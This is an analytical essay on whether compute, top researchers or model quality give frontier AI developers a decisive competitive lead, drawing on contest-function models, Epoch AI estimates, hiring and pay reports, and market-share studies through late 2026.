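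Individual training runs are stronger counterexamples. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, nearly eight times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. Epoch AI calls both estimates speculative, but the error would have to be very large for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute, although it arrived five months later. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute, but arrived eight and a half months later.

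A new method can also replace scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that in 2024 developers learned to make much better use of post-training, which improves a model after pretraining. The new techniques could deliver the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training instead of about $200 million on a larger run. Epoch AI still expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. If a method is available to everyone, the developer with more compute still has an advantage once rivals have adopted the method too.

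### How followers catch up

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that this compute falls by a factor of about three to four each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* finds that the least compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of about 16 to 60 each year.

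At the lower rates, a developer that waits seven months needs about half as much compute as the leader used. At the higher rates, it needs between a fifth and an eleventh as much. The comparison between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 implies that the compute needed falls about 15-fold a year.

Under the ratio form, progress that everyone shares doesn't change the odds between developers competing at the same time. Followers gain on the leader when they learn something the leader already knew, or when customers need only a fixed level of performance and don't mind getting it later.

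A developer can learn from a leader through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. This lets it avoid repeating some of the work behind those answers. Open weights make copying easier still, because anyone can run and modify the model. In the reinvestment example, a follower that closed half the gap in effort by copying would raise the threshold above which leads grow from m = 1 to m = 2. The effect of distillation on real models is harder to measure. Mertens and colleagues, for instance, count distillation from a stronger model as one of the developer's own techniques.

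Distillation has limits as a way to reach the frontier, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. A leader can also restrict access to its best model or delay its release, though it then gives up some revenue.

Whether followers effectively catch up with the leader depends on what users value. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One gives a model short tasks and wants as many correct results as possible. Because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent, a cheap model eventually becomes almost as good as an expensive one. The other engineer wants a model to complete ever longer tasks, and there the expensive model can stay ahead indefinitely. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* finds that a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a fivefold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete, though this figure includes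 the effects of better methods.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that two developers' scores on any measure with an upper limit will converge if both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, even at different rates. But convergence can take a long time, and the gap may first widen. Convergence also doesn't help the trailing developer if a single contract goes to whichever model is best, since the leader can win with a tiny advantage.

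### What export controls reveal

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of the frontier. If compute were extremely decisive and the controls had cut these developers off from most of it, the gap would probably be much larger.

The inference is weak because nobody knows how large the gap would be without controls. Chinese developers can use chips they already own, buy domestic ones or rent capacity abroad, and they can learn from American models. The gap may also reflect differences in money or experience. Its apparent growth since 2025 could be a delayed effect of the controls or a temporary advantage from new American models.

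Fogelson and colleagues argue that controls can work as either a delay or a ceiling. If a capability, such as finding a particular kind of software flaw, becomes useful at a fixed level, a country with less compute will reach that level later. If the advantage comes from doing better than an opponent, controls can preserve a gap for as long as they keep compute unequal. A seven-month delay could matter in a military contest even if it made little difference to most customers.

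### What could make compute more decisive

Fixed compute needs make a proportional lead in compute more valuable. Suppose a developer has C units of compute and needs F of them for basic work that doesn't distinguish its model from others, so only the remaining C − F units improve its chance of winning. One percent more compute then increases C − F by C/(C − F) percent. If fixed needs take half of the developer's compute, m doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. They would have to take 80 percent to raise m from 0.2 to 1. A developer without enough compute to meet its fixed needs has no chance of winning, whatever the value of m.

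The size of the final training run may also understate the value of compute because a company with more compute can run more experiments, which may help it find better methods sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and other development work rather than final training runs.

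If 1 percent more compute also makes a developer's private methods *a* percent more efficient, the exponent on compute rises from *m* to *m*(1 + *a*). With *m* = 0.34 and *a* = 0.5, the exponent is 0.51. For it to reach 1, *a* would have to be almost 2, so each doubling of compute would have to nearly quadruple the efficiency of methods that rivals could not copy. AI systems that do research could strengthen this effect.

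### The contest for access to compute

Developers first have to compete for compute, and the outcome depends on money, contracts and ownership. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI also finds that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips.

Owning compute is different from using it to develop frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, while Google rents out much of what it owns or uses it for other products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A challenger with enough money might therefore be able to rent capacity now used for other purposes.

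Chip owners also supply their competitors. SpaceX has rented computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026. Such deals make the contest among developers more open but leave Anthropic dependent on its competitors.

When chips or grid connections are scarce, developers compete for them more directly. If two developers each have 50 units of computing power and one buys 10 more, it leads by 1.2 to 1 when supply can grow. When supply is fixed, those 10 units come from its rival, and it leads by 1.5 to 1. Even with the larger lead, its chance of winning rises only to 52 percent at m = 0.2.

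An exclusive contract matters most if it leaves a rival with almost no compute. At m = 0.2, a hundredfold lead in compute gives the leader only a 72 percent chance of winning, but a rival with no compute can't compete. Control of compute could therefore concentrate power even if ordinary differences in compute had little effect on which developer won. The companies that own the chips might hold that power instead of the developers that use them. The amount of compute developers can afford also depends on their revenue, so success with customers may affect how much they can get in later rounds.

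### Is m below 1?

The estimates from users' choices and test questions describe single answers, but a company choosing one supplier may compare many answers and buy the model that wins most often. If m is 0.2 in each comparison and luck is independent across comparisons, 41 comparisons make the purchase about as decisive as a single contest with m = 1.

Careful testing can remove the luck in a model's individual answers, but the luck in training remains. Mertens and colleagues find that models from the same developer vary widely in performance, even after accounting for compute and release period. Models at the 90th percentile turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a developer with twice its rival's compute produces the better model about 63 percent of the time, which corresponds to an m of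 about 0.8. On a mathematics test, where the gap is 186-fold, the same calculation gives an m of about 0.55.

| Evidence | What counts as winning | m for compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o | A tester prefers the answer | 0.12–0.23 |
| Arena trend to early 2025, allowing for better methods | A user prefers the answer | 0.31–0.37 |
| Arena trend to early 2025, compute alone | A user prefers the answer | At most 0.66 |
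| Arena, June 2025 to November 2026 | A user prefers the answer | At most about 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, all models | Only one model is right | 0.34 |
| MMLU-Pro, major developers' larger models | Only one model is right | 0.20 |
| Variation between models | The model is better overall | 0.55–0.8 |

For single answers, the evidence puts m clearly below 1. For m to equal 1, each tenfold increase in compute would have to add 400 Elo points, and even the upper limit from the earlier Arena trend is 265. The race that Gan assumed implies a similar value of m, about 0.4.

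For a contest to build the best model, m is probably near 1, but the data can't show whether it is above or below 1. The 41-fold variation in efficiency includes specialised models and errors in estimating compute. Flagship models may vary less, because developers choose only their best work as flagships. If flagships from developers with equal compute varied less than about 18-fold in efficiency, m would be above 1. A company might also gain more from its total compute than from the compute in one training run.

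At m = 0.8, OpenAI's estimated 2.8-fold lead over SpaceXAI would give it the better model about 70 percent of the time. Its 1.5-fold lead over Anthropic would do so only 58 percent of the time, which is consistent with the frequent changes at the top of the rankings.

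## Does hiring the best researchers buy a decisive lead?

Developers with similar amounts of compute often build models of very different quality, and the skill of their researchers is a likely reason. A company that is behind might therefore catch up by hiring the people who know best how to use compute. Meta tried this in 2025 and drove researchers' pay to record levels for the industry.

### Offers, contracts and departures

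The largest sums reported are offers, and few final terms are public. In July 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, both confirmed that Meta was making offers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the top packages at $300 million over four years. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* quotes an OpenAI blog post about "eye-popping offers", some of which expired within hours.

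The largest reported offer was from Meta to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It could have been worth $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Tulloch refused it, joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms and announced his departure in September 2026.

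Pay in China is lower, though reports differ on how much. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite specialists' pay at 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. According to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, on the financial site 华尔街见闻, a few people at each company earn over 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

Companies also buy or invest in other companies to get their staff. Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, which prepares training data, to bring in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion to get Noam Shazeer back from his start-up, Character.AI. Shazeer then helped lead Google's Gemini models, but left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after returning.

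The best data on job moves come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports its findings. The table also includes figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) on how many recruits were still at a company two years after joining.

| Developer | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) |
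|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

The ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast a company grows as well as how well it keeps its staff. DeepMind kept its recruits almost as well as Anthropic did, but grew much more slowly. Fast growth also lowers median tenure. Anthropic's researchers reportedly have a median tenure of only 0.8 years, but a staff that grows by 150 percent a year would have about the same median even if nobody ever left.

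Counts from public profiles also conflict. Another data source, People in AI, found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, whereas Zeki found that it hired three people for every one who left. Zeki also counts engineers and other technical staff, so Meta may have gained engineers while its number of research scientists stayed flat.

### What Meta's spending bought

In 2025, Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from rivals, including 10 from OpenAI. That October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that he was focused on making Meta the leading frontier AI lab (Meta, 2025).

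Meta's accounts confirm a large increase in spending on staff, but they don't show what any individual earned. Share-based pay rose from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, while headcount grew by 6 percent (Meta, 2026). In the fourth quarter, after most of the hiring, share-based pay was 38 percent higher than a year earlier. Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) attributes the growth in employee costs to technical hires, "particularly AI talent". These figures cover the whole company and leave out cash bonuses. Even so, the $3.7 billion rise in share-based pay equals only about 5 percent of the $72.2 billion that Meta spent on data centres and other capital goods that year.

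The first results appeared within about a year. Muse Spark, which Meta had released by June 2026, was about six months behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, November 2026), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Muse Ember, which Meta added in November, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, so Meta may be more competitive on price than on capability.

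Meta's hiring therefore did not produce a quick lead, but the case doesn't show much about how much the recruits contributed. Artificial Analysis didn't score Muse Wonder Full, Meta's strongest version, so the 21-point gap probably overstates how far behind the company is. Nobody knows what Meta would have released without the recruits. Meta hired so aggressively because it was behind, so comparing its spending with its rank makes talent look less useful than it is. Extra troops look less useful than they are for the same reason when attackers bring them against well-prepared defenders.

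Meta also had less compute for frontier AI than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic at the end of 2025, which could explain part of the gap. Some of the work may still be unfinished, since new staff have to rebuild software, run experiments and wait for large training runs. Zuckerberg said in January 2026 that Meta had spent 2025 rebuilding the foundations of its AI programme. But a recruit who leaves after a year may never repay the investment. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant.

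Anthropic looks like better evidence that talent matters. Fortune (2025) reported, from SignalFire data, that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. By mid-2026, Anthropic's best model matched OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, although Anthropic had about a third less compute. The timing fits the idea that good researchers produced good models. However, people also join companies they expect to succeed, and some wanted Anthropic's shares before it went public.

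Google is a counterexample. DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in 2023 to 2 in 2026, and it lost several of its best-known scientists. Yet a Gemini model led Arena's ranking of user preferences in November 2026. The people who left may have done much of the work on that model, in which case their departure will affect only later models.

### How much depends on a few people

Scientific output is very unequal. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of chemists and physicists who had published n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number who had published one. Paper counts don't measure importance, and AI developers keep much of their best work secret. But few people seem to have experience with the largest projects. A recruiter quoted by 华尔街见闻 estimated that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining.

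Inequality of this kind lets a few hires change the balance between two developers. Suppose A and B each have 100 researchers and produce 100 units of effort, and ten stars at each company produce half of its total. If A hires five of B's stars, it has 125 units to B's 75 and wins 63 percent of the time at m = 1. If everyone were equally productive, hiring five people from B would raise A's chance only to 53 percent. The decisiveness parameter m is the same in both cases, but each star moves five units of effort from B to A, while an equally productive researcher would move one.

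Good researchers are also worth more to a company with more compute. If a new method makes compute 1 percent more productive, it is worth roughly $500 million a year to a developer that spends $50 billion on compute, but only $5 million to one that spends $500 million. A richer developer can therefore justify paying much more for the same person. Researchers also want compute, so a lead in either can help a developer gain the other. 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that American professors are leaving for AI companies largely because universities can't offer comparable computing resources.

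How much a star adds also depends on colleagues. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found in 2010 that after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda found in 2008 that star stock analysts who changed employers performed worse, on average, for at least five years. Those who moved with teammates, or to a firm with better resources, showed no significant decline. Stock analysis is very different from AI research, but the findings suggest that hiring a whole team could be worth more than hiring the same number of people from different places.

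Teams also follow their leaders to new employers without an acquisition. John Jumper led AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and two other AlphaFold researchers went to Anthropic shortly after he did. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind by August 2026.

### Why bidding can raise pay without changing the ranking

Developers can order more chips, but it takes years to train new experts in frontier models. When the supply of researchers is fixed, higher bids mostly raise their pay.

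Suppose two equal developers compete for a $10 billion prize at m = 1 and can spend money only on hiring from a pool of 200 equally skilled researchers. In equilibrium, each spends $2.5 billion to hire 100 researchers at $25 million each. If the prize doubles, each spends $5 billion and pays $50 million per researcher, but still hires 100 and wins half the time. The companies lose half the prize to competition, but that money goes to the researchers, so it isn't wasted the way money spent on duplicated experiments is.

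Much of a star researcher's price reflects what the rival company would lose. Suppose companies A and B each have 100 units of effort, and one researcher at B provides five of B's units. If A hires that researcher, it leads 105 to 95, and its chance of winning rises by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $250 million. B loses the same amount, so it would pay up to $250 million to keep the researcher. Whichever company wins the bidding, B ends up about $250 million worse off and nearly all the gain goes to the researcher. If A instead hired an equally good researcher whom B would never have employed, the gain would be only about $120 million.

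High pay is therefore poor evidence of high decisiveness. In this example, m = 0.4 would still justify an offer of $100 million, and so would m = 0.04 if the prize were $100 billion. An observer who knows only the offer can't separate the value of the prize from the researcher's effect on who wins.

Bidding can still change the ranking if one company can afford to lose more money than its rivals or is better at judging researchers. But even Meta can't spend without limit. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $10.6 billion a year earlier, mainly because capital spending and legal costs rose. Money also doesn't decide every researcher's choice of employer. Researchers told Axios that they care about influence over what a company builds and the freedom to pursue their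 own technical approach.

### What leavers take with them

When a researcher changes companies, the old employer loses that person's future work but keeps what it has already learned. The new employer gains both the future work and that knowledge. Job moves therefore spread knowledge, and they tend to narrow a lead when people move from the leader to a follower.

华尔街见闻 describes this process in China. Researchers there speak of a model's "recipe", meaning its size, data mix, training methods and the tricks a company discovers by trial and error. Zhou Chang, who worked on multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 and helped it make rapid progress on the technology behind its video model, Seedance. A core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 later joined Moonshot AI and worked on coding, one of Zhipu's strengths. Some candidates describe their employer's methods in job interviews.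 These accounts come from recruiters and insiders, who can't show how much the companies would have discovered without these hires.

ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. In the reinvestment example, small leads grow when m is above 1. If such hires let a follower close a third of the gap in effective effort before each round, m would have to be above 1.5 for small leads to grow. If specialists instead leave followers for the leader, its lead can widen because it gains their labour and any ideas it didn't already have.

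How freely researchers move between firms depends partly on whether the law enforces non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, refuses to enforce most of them. Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley by letting knowledge spread between firms. The effect on job changes can be tested in Michigan, which began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that Michigan inventors then changed jobs less often than inventors in comparable states, and that the effect was larger for people with specialised skills. Frontier AI researchers are highly specialised, so enforceable non-competes might help a leader keep its methods private. But China allows paid non-competes of up to two years, and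 its researchers still move often.

Companies can also sue over trade secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. Restricting publication to keep ideas secret, however, could encourage researchers to take those ideas to a competitor. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Zeki's researchers think that tighter publication rules may have made the company less attractive to scientists.

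Some researchers who leave start companies instead. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop. Investors who fund such teams make it harder for an established developer to turn a lead into dominance, but start-ups also have to retain their staff. By early August 2026, four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab had left within a year. Later that month, Meta hired another co-founder, Luke Metz, after he had spent time at OpenAI (MediaPost, *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts*, 2026).

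## Does the better model take the market?

Compute and good researchers win customers only if customers notice better models and are willing to switch to them. Economists can measure this response by treating customers' purchases as the prize, and the quality and price of a model as its developer's effort. For two models, A and B, the ratio form becomes

log(A's share / B's share) = c + m × log(A's quality / B's quality) − λ × log(A's price / B's price)

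Here m is the market exponent, which is decisiveness when effort is measured by quality. The price exponent λ measures how strongly customers avoid expensive models, and c is any advantage A would have at equal quality and price, such as a better-known name.

Suppose A scores 60 on a quality index and B scores 50, both charge the same price, and A sells 1.5 times as much. If c is zero, m is 2.2. But if habit would let B outsell A two to one at equal quality, m must be 6 to produce the same sales. We therefore can't identify m from a single pair of market shares.

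### Where customers can switch easily

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated this kind of equation in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every AI company. They measured each model's share of tokens, the fragments of text that customers pay for models to read and write. Their main sample covers 261 model versions between February 2024 and May 2026.

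A comparison of versions from the same developer, which removes the effect of brand, puts m at 3.0, with a standard error of 0.45. At the same price, a model that scores 10 percent higher than another gets 33 percent more use, and one that scores twice as high gets eight times as much. Quality that tests miss, such as reliability, could inflate this estimate. However, a separate index from Epoch AI gave a coefficient within 11 percent of the original.

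The exponent for compute is lower than the one for capability, just as basketball's exponent is lower for pay than for points. On a second scale that Zhang and colleagues used, an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share by about 15. The average capability of the models that customers use rises by about one standard deviation each year. The estimates in the section on computing power imply that a year's growth in training compute and improvement in methods together equal a 12- to 20-fold increase in compute. If so, m for compute is about 0.9 to 1.1.

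This rough conversion puts m close to 1, the threshold in the reinvestment example. This estimate is higher than those based on single answers, probably because software developers compare many answers before choosing a model.

How strongly a model's share responds to quality also depends on the task. A quality advantage of one standard deviation multiplies share by about 20 in programming, 8 in technology questions and only 1.7 in trivia. The same conversion puts m for compute at 1.1 to 1.3 in programming and about 0.2 in trivia.

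When customers respond strongly to quality and rivals keep improving, leads are short. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a frontier version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rivals take about four-fifths of what it loses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, earned more than 80 percent of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its next version.

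Developers keep their position longer than individual model versions do, because they carry what they have learned into the next version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this inherited capability loses 40 to 50 percent of its value each year. A developer that stopped improving would fall behind quickly, but one that kept releasing competitive models could lead for years, even though no single model led for that long.

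### Slow switching and different products

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code. Elsewhere, a company may need to test a new model, rewrite its instructions and get approval from its security staff. Slow switching makes m look too low in data from the first months after a release. If 10 percent of customers reconsider their choice each week and the long-run value of m is 3, an analyst would estimate m at about 1.0 after four weeks and 2.2 after thirteen.

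*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of these companies still sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model, which suggests they were mainly experimenting with the others. Relying on one model for everything makes the market more decisive, as when a company buys whichever model wins most of seven tasks.

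Differences between products also make the simple equation unreliable. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models lost little. The ratio form predicts that a new model takes the same proportion of customers from every existing one. Zhang and colleagues' finding that rivals take most of a version's share may differ because it covers a year, while Demirer and colleagues looked at only the 20 days after each release.

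### Who leads in each segment

Competition looks very different for consumers, who choose their own assistant. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited participants from an online panel and weighted their answers to represent American AI users.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users who make it their main one |
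|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 21% | 0.6% | 3% |

About eight times as many people mainly used ChatGPT as mainly used Claude, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index that month. Quality can't explain that gap, so most of it should be attributed to the constant c. For programming tasks, where users can more easily tell whether an answer works, ChatGPT led by only 39 to 33 percent.

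Business customers have moved much further from OpenAI, the early leader. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models had fallen from 50 to 27 percent since 2023, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent.

| Segment | Measure | Leader | Next | Changes of leader since early 2024 |
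|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants | Main assistant, June 2026 (Zou) | ChatGPT, 58% | Gemini, 25% | None |
| Business use | Spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic, 40% | OpenAI, 27% | One |
| Programming tools | Spending on models, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic, 54% | OpenAI, 21% | Probably one |
| Developer interfaces | Tokens on OpenRouter, 2025 (Demirer and colleagues) | Varies, 25–50% | Varies, 15–30% | At least two in 2025 |

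On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent in early 2025, Google's passed 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took the lead after releasing a fast, cheap programming model in August. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 existed that February.

Concentration also depends on how broadly one defines the market. Economists measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares in percent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal companies. Demirer and colleagues found values of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming and nearly 8,000 for translation, but a much lower value for OpenRouter as a whole. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal companies to about five.

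### Revenue and the counting of partner sales

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its amended securities filing (reported in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's revenue that quarter was about $10 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026).

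The two figures aren't directly comparable because the companies count partner sales differently. If a cloud company sells $100 of a developer's model and passes on $60, the developer can record either $100 as revenue and $40 as a cost, or only $60 as revenue. Anthropic records the full amount. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) explains that a widely reported $70 billion figure for OpenAI had been adjusted upward to match Anthropic's method. Under OpenAI's own method, the figure was about $50 billion.

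If the same adjustment applied to quarterly revenue, OpenAI's $10 billion would become $14 billion, and Anthropic's revenue would be about 1.2 times OpenAI's instead of 1.7 times.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that links the lack of growth largely to the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. OpenAI calculates the figure by combining current subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

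A few months earlier, Anthropic's models had disappointed some customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models were weaker than OpenAI's. Its revenue still rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, compared with about 50 percent for OpenAI, so the ratio of their revenues hardly changed. Business customers as a whole may respond to quality much more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do, or the difference in quality may have been small.

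Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers' remaining contractual commitments came to about $10.8 billion, less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic now offers discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would make its position more secure.

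So far, customers have stayed, and those who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But revenue depends heavily on a few of them. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### What could lead to a single winner

A developer pays the same to create a model whether a thousand customers use it or a billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, from revenue of $16.3 billion. A rival with half the revenue would have to spend about 120 percent of its revenue to match that research budget. This is a strong economy of scale, although investors can cover the shortfall for as long as they expect the rival to catch up.

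Lately, investors have favoured the company with more revenue. According to Landymore, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. In the reinvestment example, this kind of funding helps a lead grow.

User data could create another advantage if conversations with customers help a developer improve its models. Suppose that 1 percent more market share relative to a rival improves relative quality by d percent. The better model then gains more customers, which improves it again, and the exponent on the original difference in quality rises from m to

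m / (1 − md)

With m = 3 and d = 0.1, it rises to 4.3. If d reached one-third, any small lead would keep growing until one developer had the whole market. There is no good estimate of d for language models, but Anthropic matched OpenAI's models by mid-2026 despite ChatGPT's much larger consumer base. The effect may be stronger for programming tools, where an AI developer can see whether the code its model supplied worked.

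Memory makes an assistant more useful to its existing users without improving it for anyone else. In an interview for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one person avoided switching because Gemini's memory already included their love of birds, and teaching Claude the same things would take too much effort. This advantage raises c, so a rival may need to be much better to win the user over.

Yet about 43 percent of the users in Zou's survey relied on different assistants for different tasks. Among users who had ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 percent trusted Claude more, even though far fewer made it their main assistant. Some of ChatGPT's advantage therefore seems to come from people who haven't tried the alternatives. That advantage could shrink as they try them, but trust is only one of the reasons people choose an assistant.

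Companies that control phones, office software or social networks can put their own assistant in front of people who never looked for one, but that doesn't guarantee those people will make it their main assistant. In Zou's survey, slightly more people had recently used Copilot than Claude, but only about half as many used Copilot as their main assistant. Meta promotes Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Instagram, but only 3 percent of the assistant's users made it their main one. Gemini did much better, perhaps because Google combined wide distribution with a stronger model.

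### What helps several developers survive

Low prices let weaker models win a large share of use, though usually a smaller share of revenue. Zhang and colleagues estimate λ at 0.84 using the same index that gives m = 3.0. A model with 80 percent of the leader's quality at a tenth of its price would then get 78 percent of the tokens sold for the two models, but only 26 percent of the revenue.

This result is sensitive to λ, which the data can't measure well. Better models tend to cost more, so any quality that the tests miss makes customers seem to care less about price than they do. If λ were above about 1.3, the cheap model would earn more than the leader. Demirer and colleagues found that a 1 percent price increase reduced use by 1.1 percent when several companies sold the same open model. That estimate holds quality fixed, but it describes how customers choose between sellers of one model,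 not between models.

Meta's Muse Ember follows this strategy. Open-weight models put even more pressure on prices because any company with suitable chips can sell access to them. They cost nearly 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured quality. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December.

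That fall came from cheap closed models, especially xAI's, so low prices don't protect open developers from competition. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that many models priced near zero attract little use because customers don't find them reliable enough. In an economic model from the Toulouse School of Economics, customers with low-value tasks switch to cheap open models, while those with valuable tasks stay with premium ones. Both kinds of developer can survive, but premium developers earn most of the profit.

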